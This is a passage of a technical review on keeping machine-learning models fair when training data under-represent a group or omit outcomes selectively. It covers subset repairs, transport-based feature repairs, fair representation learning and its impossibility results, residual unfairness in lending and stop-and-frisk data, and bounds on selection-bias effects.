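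Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs*, tested repair by deletion on US census survey data in which 20% of the people had a disability. They added errors at a rate four times as high for people with disabilities as for everyone else. The smallest set of deletions that repaired the data kept 64.25% of the records, but people with disabilities fell to 9% of the remaining data. A faster, approximate method deleted all the records of people with disabilities.

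When the cleaned data then had to keep the original 20% share of people with disabilities, the best solution kept only 34.25% of the records. For every 10,000 original records, this requirement raises the number of records kept for people with disabilities from about 580 to 685, and cuts the number kept for other people from about 5,850 to 2,740. Nearly all of the correction to the group's share therefore comes from discarding other people's records.

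Weighting would preserve a larger effective sample in this case. If a developer kept the 6,425 records from ordinary cleaning and weighted people with disabilities to 20%, the effective sample size would be about 5,600, compared with 3,425 records under the share requirement. However, weighting could not correct for skewed selection if the records with errors came from people in unusual circumstances.

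Preserving a group's share can also require very few extra deletions. Liu and colleagues cleaned real errors out of flight records from two websites. With 2,000 records, ordinary cleaning deleted 47.25% of them and reduced the smaller website's share from 42% to 31%. Keeping the original shares required deleting 47.5%. When many sets of deletions are almost equally small, a program can choose one that preserves the groups' shares, but it must be programmed to do so.

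### Collecting new records

New records of B add information, which reweighting or copying existing records cannot do. In the earlier example, B had 50 of 1,000 records and the full correction gave an effective sample size of 190. Adding 50 records of B would raise it to 362, while adding 950 records of A would raise it only to 195, and no number of A's records could take it above 200.

A fairly small random sample of B from the target population, with true labels, can show whether the gap in base rates is real, which more records from the same skewed source cannot do. With 100 people, the standard error of the estimated base rate is about 0.05, usually small enough to tell a true rate of 1/2 from one of 1/3. The sample would be too small to train most models, but an analyst could use it to set the weights for the 1,500 records of B in the running example.

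## Transforming features so that the groups look alike

Some repairs change the recorded facts about each person so that, for example, incomes have the same distribution in groups A and B. Reweighting and adding records leave those facts unchanged.

### Matching people by rank

*Certifying and removing disparate impact*, by Feldman and colleagues, describes a simple way to do this. For each feature, a developer ranks people within their own group, pairs people of the same rank across groups, and gives both a common value between their original ones. Suppose each group has five applicants, the feature is income in thousands of dollars, and the common value is the midpoint.

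| Rank in group | Income in A | Income in B | Both after full repair | A after half repair | B after half repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Second | 40 | 26 | 33 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| Middle | 50 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Fourth | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Highest | 80 | 64 | 72 | 76 | 68 |

With a cutoff of 48, a lender would approve three people in A and one in B before the repair, and two in each group after it. A partial repair moves everyone only part of the way. With the half repair, the lender would approve two people in A and one in B.

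The order of people within each group stays the same, so a model can still rank them by income within their group. It can no longer compare incomes across groups, since someone in A who earns $50,000 and someone in B who earns $30,000 now have the same recorded income. If income affects repayment in the same way in both groups, the model will underestimate one person's chance of repaying and overestimate the other's.

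When the groups differ in size, the developer matches percentiles instead of individuals, which can be unreliable when one group has few records. With 4,000 records of A and 50 of B, the top tenth of B's incomes consists of five people, so a different sample of B could give quite different repaired values. The method also doesn't specify how to repair data for people who were not in the original table.

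### The cheapest way to move a distribution

Optimal transport usually minimizes the sum of the squared distances that records move. For a single feature, pairing by rank gives the smallest sum. For the two lowest earners in each group above, pairing 30 with 20 and 40 with 26 gives 10² + 14² = 296, while the crossed pairing gives 4² + 20² = 416. People have no single ranking on several features at once, but a computer can still search for the pairing with the smallest sum.

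Moving both groups to the distribution halfway between them distorts the data less than moving one group all the way to the other. If two people, one from each group, are a distance d apart, moving each of them halfway gives a total squared distance of (d/2)² + (d/2)² = d²/2, instead of d² for moving one of them the whole way. Moving both groups also divides the distortion equally between them.

### Repairing people who were not in the table

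Langbridge and colleagues extend this approach to new people and to groups with few records. They divide people into four subgroups by a protected attribute, such as sex, and an unprotected one, such as having more than a high-school education. They align men's and women's features separately at each level of education. This is meant to remove differences that depend directly on sex while keeping those that education explains, so the data need less change.

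It also gives a weaker guarantee than demographic parity. Suppose a model approves 60% of people with more education and 20% of the rest, regardless of group. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have more education, the model approves 44% of A and 32% of B. This matters little in the Adult data because about 56% of women and 54% of men have more than a high-school education, according to Langbridge and colleagues' figures.

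The first step is to estimate each subgroup's distribution. The estimate starts as a flat distribution with a thousandth of the weight of one record, and each new record divides the range of values more finely. A stopping rule measures how much each record changes the estimate, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Collection ends when a smoothed version of this change falls below 0.01. In simulations, subgroups whose features took few distinct values needed fewer records. A poor starting guess made the rule collect more records rather than stop too early.

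The rule may require a long wait when a subgroup is rare. Langbridge and colleagues acknowledge that data on protected attributes are often expensive to collect, and present the rule as a way to avoid collecting more than necessary.

The second step is to compute a transport plan for each level of education. The plan is a table with a row for each representative value among women and a column for each among men. Each entry is the amount of probability to match between that pair of values. Suppose a new woman is 31 and the nearest women's values in the table are 30 and 34. The repair assigns her to 30 with probability 3/4 and to 34 with probability 1/4. Suppose she is assigned to 30, and that row matches two thirds of its probability to men's age 36 and one third to 38. The repair then draws 36 with probability 2/3 or 38 with probability 1/3. Her repaired age is halfway between 30 and the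 age drawn, so either 33 or 34.

Two women of the same age can therefore get different repaired ages. The repair also applies a different rule to each sex, so whoever uses the model must know the sex of every new applicant. It treats the groups differently as openly as separate cutoffs do, but at an earlier stage.

### How well the transport repair worked

Langbridge and colleagues measure how much a feature still depends on sex after the repair. They calculate the divergence between men's and women's distributions at each education level, in both directions, average the results, and divide this average by its value before the repair. A result of 0 means that the feature no longer depends on sex at a given education level, 1 means no improvement, and anything above 1 means that the repair increased the dependence.

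They also measure damage, the average divergence between the original and repaired distributions, because a developer could make the groups identical by giving everyone the same value. But damage doesn't measure how much information about the label is lost. Adding $10,000 to everyone's income could cause considerable damage without making prediction any harder.

In one simulation, the researchers varied the share of people at one education level from 2.5% to 50%, with equal numbers from each protected group at each level. The repair worked equally well at every share, as expected, because the stopping rule determines how many records each subgroup supplies, regardless of its share of the population. A version that sampled in fixed proportions did worse even when the two levels were equally common. They attribute this to incomplete learning of some subgroups.

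They then compared their method with two earlier ones on simulated data in which the subgroups made up 12% to 42% of the population. If their logarithms are natural, their method left about 0.5% of the original dependence in new records, compared with 1.5% for an earlier transport method, but it did about a third more damage (0.431 against 0.325). The rank-matching repair of Feldman and colleagues could not handle new records.

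The comparison gives the new method an advantage. The older methods received the same total number of records, but in population proportions, so they had fewer from the rarest subgroups. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the new method's extra data on these subgroups, and the experiment does not separate this part from any improvement due to the repair itself. A developer could probably improve the older methods too by collecting more records of rare subgroups.

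On the Adult data, Langbridge and colleagues repaired three features and measured the share of the dependence on sex that was left.

| Feature | Rank matching, training records | Transport repair, training records | Transport repair, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.137 |
| Capital gain | 0.222 | 0.137 | 0.210 |
| Capital loss | 3.106 | 0.564 | 0.302 |

Both methods removed almost all of the dependence of age on sex in the training records. The transport repair removed more than 99% of it there but 86% on new records, where 33 times as much dependence remained. A developer who checked only the training records would therefore overestimate how well the repair works on new ones.

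Rank matching made capital loss 3.1 times more dependent on sex. This may be because most people in the data have no capital losses, so most ranks are tied. The transport repair did better on new records than on training records for this feature, which suggests that the measurement is noisy. Langbridge and colleagues do not report how much the results for the Adult data varied between runs.

### Repairing one feature at a time

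In these experiments, Langbridge and colleagues repaired each feature separately, although they say the method can be extended to several features together. Separate repairs do not guarantee demographic parity for a model that combines features. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high debts, so each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. Everyone with a high income has high debts in group A and low debts in group B. A lender that approves only people with high incomes and low debts will approve nobody in A and half of B.

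Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that a classifier using two sets of features can be completely unfair even when no classifier using either set alone can be unfair. Their proof uses equalized odds as the fairness criterion, and they note that similar statements hold for demographic parity. A developer therefore has to check combinations of features as well as each feature, which takes many more records of B.

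### When the records are skewed

A transport repair can create an unfair gap if B's records are not typical of B. In the running example, suppose one feature is 1 for 80% of actual positives and 20% of actual negatives, and 0 for everyone else. In the population, half of each group has a 1. The data are missing half of B's positives, so only 40% of B's records have a 1.

If we match the two groups by rank, 1s pair with 1s and 0s with 0s, except in a tenth of each group, where someone in A with a 1 pairs with someone in B with a 0. The repair moves both values to 0.5, which lowers a fifth of A's 1s and raises a sixth of B's 0s. A model that approves everyone with a repaired value of 1 approves 40% of each group in the data.

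In the population, the same repair and model approve 40% of group A and 50% of group B, with true positive rates of 0.64 and 0.8. A model using the original feature would have satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds. A stopping rule does not prevent these disparities, because the additional records come from the same skewed source.

### Which fairness criteria follow

Langbridge and colleagues trained no classifier, and their measure of dependence does not use labels. Making features look alike therefore leaves open how often a model will be wrong about each group. Parikh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment that lead to different criteria:

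- Full alignment gives the transformed features the same distribution in both groups. Every model that uses only those features then satisfies demographic parity.
- Within-label alignment gives them the same distribution among the two groups' positives, and also among their negatives. Every model that uses only those features then satisfies equalized odds.

They tested both on five tabular data sets and on two diagnoses from chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They used the tabular data in its original form, with equalized base rates, and with 50% or 75% of the positives in the lower-base-rate group removed. The results below are for the 50% removal. Each cell gives the figure with no alignment, full alignment and within-label alignment, averaged over three runs. AUC again measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives.

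| Task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.18 / 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.63 / 0.34 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
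| Taiwan credit | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 |

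Full alignment nearly achieved demographic parity on all seven tasks, but it widened the equalized odds gap on four of them and the predictive parity gap on all seven. On the Adult data, it cut the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 and lowered accuracy from 78% to 69%. When base rates differ, demographic parity sets a minimum for the two groups' combined errors, and none of Parikh and colleagues' models fell below that minimum.

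Within-label alignment on the Adult data narrowed both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap, with an accuracy of 75%, but widened the predictive parity gap from 0.18 to 0.40. The wider gap follows from the difference in base rates, since about 6% of the women and 31% of the men were high earners after the removal. If a model had a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both groups, 64% of its positive predictions for men would be right, compared with 20% for women.

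The Communities and Crime results, where within-label alignment did not help, rest on a test set of only 400 records.

### What the test data can show

Parikh and colleagues removed positives from their test data as well as their training data. The table therefore describes a population in which 6% of women really are high earners. It does not show how a model would perform if a bank trained it on data with missing positives and used it on a complete population.

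In another experiment that comes closer to that, they trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with increasingly unequal ones, while the features of each group's positives and negatives stayed the same. With full alignment, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With within-label alignment, the equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. Within-label alignment should therefore still work when omission depends on the label, as equalized odds does, but not when labels are wrong or omission depends on features.

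Another table in the same paper conflicts with the main result for Adult. It lists individual runs of within-label alignment with equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, rather than 0.08. In those runs, separate models could still predict a person's sex from the transformed features within each label, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.55 in the main results. The transformation had probably not aligned the groups closely, so achieving the small gap depends on finding settings that align them well.

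The equalized odds gap also depends on the cutoff. The main results use the cutoff that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which was about 0.2 for Adult. With a cutoff of 0.5, Adult's gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06 with full alignment, but this was because the model labelled very few people positive, not because it had become better at finding high-earning women. Its accuracy was 78%, and labelling everyone a low earner would be about 77% accurate.

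### Partial alignment

On the X-rays, moderate full alignment was better for equalized odds than strong full alignment. For edema, the equalized odds gap was 0.102 without alignment, 0.019 at a medium setting and 0.048 at the strongest setting. The demographic parity gap fell at each step, from 0.147 to 0.070 and then 0.009. The pattern was the same for cardiomegaly.

In the test data, about 21% of women and 31% of men had edema. The original model detected a smaller share of the sick women than of the sick men, so bringing the selection rates closer also brought the error rates closer. Making the selection rates nearly equal overcorrected, because fewer women were sick. A partial repair can therefore help a developer who wants equalized odds, but the right amount depends on the base rates and on which group the original model served worse.

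Complete alignment was also difficult to achieve. Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations of various methods on the edema task and checked whether other models could still recover a patient's sex. Some methods stopped linear models from recovering sex, but more flexible models still recovered it with an AUC of 0.83 or more. In a larger test of adversarial training, in which the model learns to prevent a second model from guessing the group, sex was still recoverable with an AUC of 0.95, even though the demographic parity gap had halved. The guarantee for every later model holds only if the repair has removed information about the group, and a smaller fairness gap is poor evidence that it has.

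That guarantee is also more than a developer needs for a single decision. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues aligned only the model's final scores and got the same demographic parity gap as with full alignment of the features, about 0.01. The AUC was 0.81 with aligned scores and 0.71 with aligned features, so on these data, protecting against every model that someone might train lowered the AUC by 0.10.

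Within-label alignment can hide differences that a doctor would want to see. Suppose both groups have the same share of sick patients, but those in group B usually arrive later and sicker. Aligning the sick patients across the two groups gives a severely ill patient in B the same transformed features as a moderately ill patient in A. The model may detect illness equally often in both groups, but the same features no longer indicate the same severity.

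### Why no repair is fair for every later task

Lechner and colleagues prove that repairing a data set cannot guarantee that every classifier trained on it will be fair, even for demographic parity, if the people to whom the classifier applies can change. Some researchers had hoped that a public body could repair a data set once, with such a guarantee, and release it for any purpose.

To prove this, suppose a rule accepts some people and rejects others. It must then accept some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population made up only of those people, it accepts all of one group and none of the other. Real populations are less extreme, but at a bank branch near a university, most applicants from B might be students and most from A professors. A repair that equalized the two groups' incomes nationally would not equalize them there.

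One of their illustrations overstates the problem, because demographic parity compares each group's selection rate, and a change in the groups' sizes alone doesn't affect it. In the illustration, a data set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a branch has 80 and 37 applicants. They argue that this change in the ratio matters for demographic parity.

For equalized odds, the guarantee fails even when the population stays the same and only the task changes. Suppose a repaired data set still allows perfect prediction of who will repay a loan and who will move house. Half of group A and a third of group B will repay, and half of each group will move. The guarantee covers every classifier, even one used for a task it wasn't built for, so the perfect predictor of moving must satisfy equalized odds when someone uses it to decide about loans.

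Let a be the share of movers among people who repay, and c the share among those who don't. Equalized odds requires a and c to be the same in both groups, so

a/2 + c/2 = 1/2 in A, and a/3 + 2c/3 = 1/2 in B

The only solution is a = c = 1/2, which means that moving is unrelated to repayment in each group. If someone uses the perfect prediction of repayment to predict who will move, it labels 1/2 of A's movers positive but only 1/3 of B's, so it violates equalized odds. The general theorem covers any two different tasks in which at least one has unequal base rates.

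The result depends on how strong the guarantee must be. Lechner and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who may choose the most unfair classifier available, from one who only wants accuracy. In this example, the second user would choose the classifier that is perfect for each task, and both classifiers would satisfy equalized odds. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible user. It does not apply to repairing data for one known task, with its own labels and applicants.

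### What fair features can still predict

Even for a single task, a developer might want features that satisfy both kinds of alignment, so that every model using them has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, such features carry no information about the label, for the same reason that scores meeting both criteria carry none.

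For approximate alignment, they prove a bound that applies to any yes-or-no classifier. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (selection-rate gap + error-rate gap) / |p_A − p_B|

where the error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For the classifier in the running example, the left side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the base rates are 1/2 and 1/3, the two gaps must therefore add up to at least 0.1, and the whole amount is in the selection rates. Replacing the features of a random half of the people with a constant that the model rejects would halve the gap to 0.05, but also halve the difference between the true and false positive rates to 0.3.

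The Dutch results of Parikh and colleagues show how much the choice of which fairness gap to accept can affect accuracy. The demographic parity and equalized odds gaps add up to 0.32 with full alignment and 0.30 with within-label alignment, but accuracy was 64% with full alignment and 81% with within-label alignment. Within-label alignment left nearly all of the gap in the selection rates and preserved far more information.

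Matsui Smola and Smola compared three existing methods for learning fair features with the bound on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most fell well short. A separate randomized cutoff for each group, calculated directly from a model's scores, reached the bound up to the most informative rule with equal error rates. Existing feature repairs thus lose more information than the base rates require. However, cutoffs cover only one decision, and a repaired data set may have to serve many models.

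When features can take unlimited values, the theorem about finite lists of criteria also limits what a developer can verify about a repair. For example, checking that two groups have the same average income doesn't show that they have the same share of very poor people. In a related test on the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues made the model's average scores equal across groups, separately for positives and negatives. The equalized odds gap, which had been 0.055, remained between 0.05 and 0.08 because the rest of each distribution still differed.

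This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. A feature with ten categories needs only nine comparisons, and on COMPAS the difference left after the two best comparisons was too small for Matsui Smola and Smola to measure.

If the base rates differ only because positives from B are missing from the data, a developer who tried to satisfy both kinds of alignment would discard information to resolve a conflict that does not exist in the population.

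### When the test data share the bias

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether hiding group membership can improve predictions, apart from making the groups' results more equal. They divide a patient's features into those caused by the disease and those caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion would be a disease feature and the colour of the surrounding skin a group feature. They would call the data unbiased if the lesion alone predicted the recorded diagnosis as well as the lesion and skin colour together.

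A repair should be effective, meaning that it removes group information that ordinary training would have used. It should also be harmless, meaning that the repaired features predict the label in the test data as well as the original features do. A proof shows that no repair can be both if the training and test data have the same distribution.

Given enough data, ordinary training uses skin colour only if it helps to predict the label. A repair can therefore be effective only if skin colour was helpful in the training data, and harmless only if it is not helpful in the test data. These conditions cannot both hold when the training and test data have the same distribution. Most studies randomly divide one data set into training and test records, which gives both parts the same bias, so a useful repair will look harmful or pointless.

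Jones and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data, so it does not rule out a benefit from hiding skin colour when data are scarce. With only 50 records of B, ordinary training could pick up a chance association between skin colour and disease. Hiding skin colour might then improve predictions, even on test data from the same source.

Their experiments used five collections of X-rays, skin images and eye images, with 11 combinations of data set and protected attribute. When they trained and tested on unaltered data, adversarial training to hide the group left accuracy about the same or lowered it in every combination. They then altered one group's training records in three ways and tested on the unaltered data:

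- Corrupting the group's images made the disease look different in that group. Hiding group membership helped the affected group when it was easy to identify from the images.
- Dropping some of the group's records changed its base rate. Hiding group membership gave little benefit.
- Corrupting the group's labels imitated biased diagnosis. Hiding group membership again gave little benefit.

The experiment with dropped records is the closest to label-dependent omission, because its training data had a false base rate and its test data had the correct one. Hiding the group is a poor remedy for that. When one group seems to have more of the disease, the features of the disease also carry information about the group, so a model would have to discard some of what it needs for the diagnosis to hide the group completely.

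For all three kinds of bias, hiding the group had a better effect on accuracy when the group was easier to identify from the images. When it was hard to identify, hiding it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of the group and of the disease may overlap in those images, so removing the signs of the group also damages those of the disease.

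## Whether fairness measured on the data holds in the population

Testing a model on records held back from training cannot reveal an error that those records share with the training data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three US healthcare systems. After hospitals across the country adopted it, critics found that it generalized poorly.

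### Equal rates among approved borrowers

A lender learns who repays only among the people it approves, but its new model will score every applicant. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study models adjusted to equalize true positive rates across groups on such data. They call the gap in those rates that remains in the population residual unfairness.

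Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants who would repay, half with high credit scores and half with medium ones. In the past, a lender approved everyone with a high score, but only 80% of people with medium scores in A and 20% in B.

| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, approved | 500 | 500 |
| Middling score, approved | 400 | 100 |
| Middling score, refused | 100 | 400 |

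A model that accepts only high scores has a true positive rate of 0.5 in both groups. On the lender's data, the rate appears to be 500/900, or 0.56, in A and 500/600, or 0.83, in B, so the model looks unfair to A. To equalize the rates at 0.83, the developer lowers A's cutoff until the model also accepts 62.5% of A's middling scorers. In the population, the true positive rate is then 0.81 in A and still 0.5 in B. The adjustment has created a gap of 31 percentage points, and it harms B, the group that the lender had screened more harshly.

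In general, if the rates are equal on the data, then in the population

TPR_A − TPR_B = (fall in B's rate) − (fall in A's rate)

where each fall is the rate on the data minus the rate in the population. Here B's rate falls by 0.33 and A's by 0.02. Past screening usually favours high scores in both groups, so both rates fall. Kallus and Zhou prove that B loses whenever its rate falls further than A's throughout the range that contains both groups' cutoffs. What matters is how the approved people who would repay compare with everyone in their own group who would repay. If the lender had approved few people in B but chosen them at random, B's rate would not fall at all.

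Kallus and Zhou illustrate the condition with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half in each group. The disadvantaged group has fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Equalizing the true positive rates on the approved loans, at any level from 0.58 to 0.95, left that group with the lower rate among all applicants. In their formulas, each applicant's chance of past approval equals the chance of repayment. Residual unfairness can therefore arise without a prejudiced lender, because a lender that screens on risk will screen more harshly in a group with lower scores.

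The harm can also fall on a different group if the screening changes slightly. Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% with the lowest incomes from a data set of credit card holders and found that equalizing the rates on the rest would disadvantage people under about 32, over a range of cutoffs. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, equalizing the rates would disadvantage the older group.

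### Correcting the rates with outside data

Weights can undo this kind of distortion. Kallus and Zhou give each record the weight

P(in the target population | features, group) / P(in the data | features, group)

and estimate a group's true positive rate as the total weight of its recorded positives that the model labels positive, divided by the total weight of all its recorded positives. If the target population is everyone who applies, the weight is 1 divided by the chance of approval. In the example, middling scorers get a weight of 1.25 in A and 5 in B. The model that accepts only high scores then has an estimated rate of 500/(500 + 400 × 1.25) in A and 500/(500 + 100 × 5) in B, which is 0.5 in both. A developer who equalized the weighted rates would have left that model alone.

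This correction has three requirements:

- Outside data on the target population. A lender that kept its rejected applications can estimate each applicant's chance of approval from them. Police records contain nobody whom the police did not stop, so an analyst needs another source, such as a census.
- Omission that depends only on recorded features and group. Kallus and Zhou note that this fails if some applicants go to another lender and the more creditworthy ones have more such options.
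- Some recorded cases of every kind of person in the population.

Even when all three hold, weights can be very large for people who had little chance of entering the data. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that learning with such weights can have high variance.

### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou applied the method to Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City programme that let police officers stop and question people on reasonable suspicion, and sometimes search them. Officers stopped about 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in around 90% of the stops.

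They trained a logistic regression on records of people whom officers suspected of having a weapon. The model predicted who was innocent, meaning that a search would find no weapon. The hypothetical policy would search everyone whose predicted chance of innocence fell below a cutoff. "Positive" here means innocent, so a false negative is an innocent person whom the policy targets. They set a cutoff for each racial group so that the policy targeted 11% of the innocent people in every group in the data. They also made a stricter version that satisfied equalized odds.

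Their target population was the whole city. They took the number of people of each race in each police precinct from census survey data and weighted the stops to match. They had no such data on the other features, which included sex and 30 indicators of reasons for suspicion. They assumed that within each precinct and racial group, these features were distributed the same way across the city as among the people police had stopped.

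| Group | Equal opportunity, on the data | Equal opportunity, city estimate | Equalized odds, on the data | Equalized odds, city estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

The table gives the share of innocent people whom each policy would wrongly target. Each policy meets its own fairness criterion on the data, but in the estimates for the city, white people have the lowest rate under both. The equalized odds policy also missed 20% of armed people in every group on the data, but in the city estimates it missed 22% of armed white people and 12% of armed white Hispanic people.

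Within a racial group, the weights differ only by precinct. The rise from 11% to 20% for white Hispanic people therefore comes entirely from giving more weight to precincts where the police had stopped few of them relative to the number who lived there. This supports the claim that rates that are equal on the data need not be equal elsewhere.

The city figures are much less certain. Officers chose whom to stop based on behavior, so the residents they did not stop probably gave fewer reasons for suspicion. The 20% is best understood as the error rate if the police had spread their stops across the city in proportion to where people live, not as a prediction of the share of all innocent white Hispanic residents the policy would target. Kallus and Zhou also capped the weights at 10, and their results table has no confidence intervals.

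### When past decisions used unrecorded information

Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that if past decision-makers knew things that the data leave out, their harsher treatment of a group can make a model trained on the results more favourable to that group.

Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants from two groups, A and B, but records only their income and debts. In each group, half the people with a certain income and debts are reliable and have a 90% chance of repaying, and half are unreliable and have a 50% chance, so the true average is 70%. If the officer approves all of these people in A but only the reliable ones in B, the recorded repayment rates are 70% in A and 90% in B. A model trained on those records will overestimate the repayment rate of people in B with that income and debts, and the bank will approve some who cannot repay.

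Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They tested it on stop-and-frisk searches from 2008 to 2013, hiding the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and deleting some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, the model placed fewer of them in the top half of predicted risk. Officers who search a group on weak grounds find contraband less often, so the model predicts lower risk for that group.

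The reversal depends on what the model learns to predict. When Rambachan and Roth trained it to predict whether officers would search someone, or counted everyone officers had not searched as carrying nothing, more bias put more African Americans in the top half.

The two results do not contradict each other, because Kallus and Zhou's interpretation of their scores and their weighting method both assume that past decisions depended only on recorded features. A real lender may have screened B more harshly on both recorded and unrecorded facts. Harsher screening on recorded facts would tend to make an equal opportunity adjustment too harsh on B, and harsher screening on unrecorded facts would make the model's scores for B too generous. The lender cannot tell from its records which effect is larger.

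### People with no records

Weighting makes recorded people stand in for similar people who are missing. If the lender refused everyone below a certain income, nobody in the data can stand in for them, and the formula for the weight divides by zero.

Suppose B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are below the income line and have no repayment records. The model rejects all 300. Of the other 700, 400 repay, and the model accepts 320 of those 400. If none of the 300 would repay, the model's true positive rate is 320/400, or 0.8. If all of them would, it is 320/700, or 0.46. Every rate in between is also consistent with the data, and recording more applicants above the line would not narrow the range. A census would not narrow it either, because it could count the people below the line but not how many of them would repay.

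An analyst can estimate repayment for the missing people by extending a trend, for instance by assuming that repayment keeps falling with income below the line as it does above it. The estimate then depends on that assumption, which the analyst cannot check against the data.

The other option is to obtain the missing outcomes through exploration, in which a lender approves some applicants it would normally refuse and sees who repays. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* discusses making approval more likely when the model is more uncertain about the applicant. In its simulations, exploration could improve fairness measures without reducing the lender's returns. It also describes a legal risk: two applicants with the same features may get different decisions, which could breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. The consequences of exploration may be unacceptable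 in criminal justice or employment. The lender may also learn little. If it approves 30 people below its usual approval threshold and half of them repay, the estimated repayment rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### Scores and comparisons under selection

Fairness criteria based on scores can also hold on the data but fail in the population. Pfohl and colleagues simulated data that kept 80% of positives and 40% of negatives in both groups. This doubles the odds of being positive, so a score of 0.5 learned from the data corresponds to a true chance of 33%. The scores are wrong by the same amount in each group, so people with equal scores still have equal chances. In another simulation, the data kept 80% of negatives in both groups but 50% of positives in one group and 25% in the other. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a true chance of 62% in the first group and 76%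 in the second, yet the scores would appear well calibrated for both groups if tested on the selected data.

Pfohl and colleagues also caution against the opposite error of treating every difference in performance as a fault in the model. Even with unlimited representative data, the best possible model usually has different error rates in different groups, because the groups' features differ. They suggest weighting the whole population so that its features match those of group B, then comparing the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on B. If the two agree, the difference in features accounts for B's result.

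In Californian census data, this comparison explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when the task was predicting income than when it was predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

The method has a weakness that matters when B has few records. If a model does not use group membership and was trained on too few people on low incomes to predict well for them, it may be equally inaccurate for people on low incomes in A and B. B's higher error rate will then appear in the weighted comparison to result from its lower incomes. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from a limit that even the best model would face.

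### Bounding the worst case

Analysts rarely know everything that determined who entered the data. Liu, Wang and Altman therefore calculate an upper bound on a model's average loss in the target population. They need full data from that population on some causes of selection, such as income and education, but only the average and variance of other variables.

The method weights the records so that the known causes of selection match the population. It then looks for further variables that must also have affected selection if the averages and variances are to match. The analyst may not know how common each value of these further causes is in the population, so the bound uses the worst case, which for each combination of features and label is the value of the further causes at which that combination is most frequent.

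Suppose selection into the data depends only on disability, and we do not know how common disability is in the target population. In the data, the model gives false positives for 20% of disabled patients and false negatives for 5%. For other patients, the figures are 5% and 10%. If each kind of error occurs for only one combination of features and label, the bound adds the worse figure for each kind, 20% and 10%, to give 30%. The total error rate is 25% for disabled patients and 15% for others, so no mixture of the two groups could exceed 25%. The bound therefore holds but is somewhat higher than necessary.

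Liu, Wang and Altman tested the method on health records from All of Us, a US research programme, by simulating selection from 255,612 participants. The true loss was at or below the method's bound in 97% of cases, allowing for a small tolerance, compared with 82% for the estimate from the next best method, which weighted only on the known causes. However, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.06 on average, measured in log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions). They also trained models on patients from a single US hospital and used All of Us as the target population. The estimates were close to the true performance for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the conditions for which they could check.

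The bound still relies on every kind of person in the population appearing in the data, and it can be too low when the sample is small. It also covers average loss over everyone, but a fairness audit needs separate losses for A and B. Liu, Wang and Altman leave bounds for subgroups to future work.

### Small test groups

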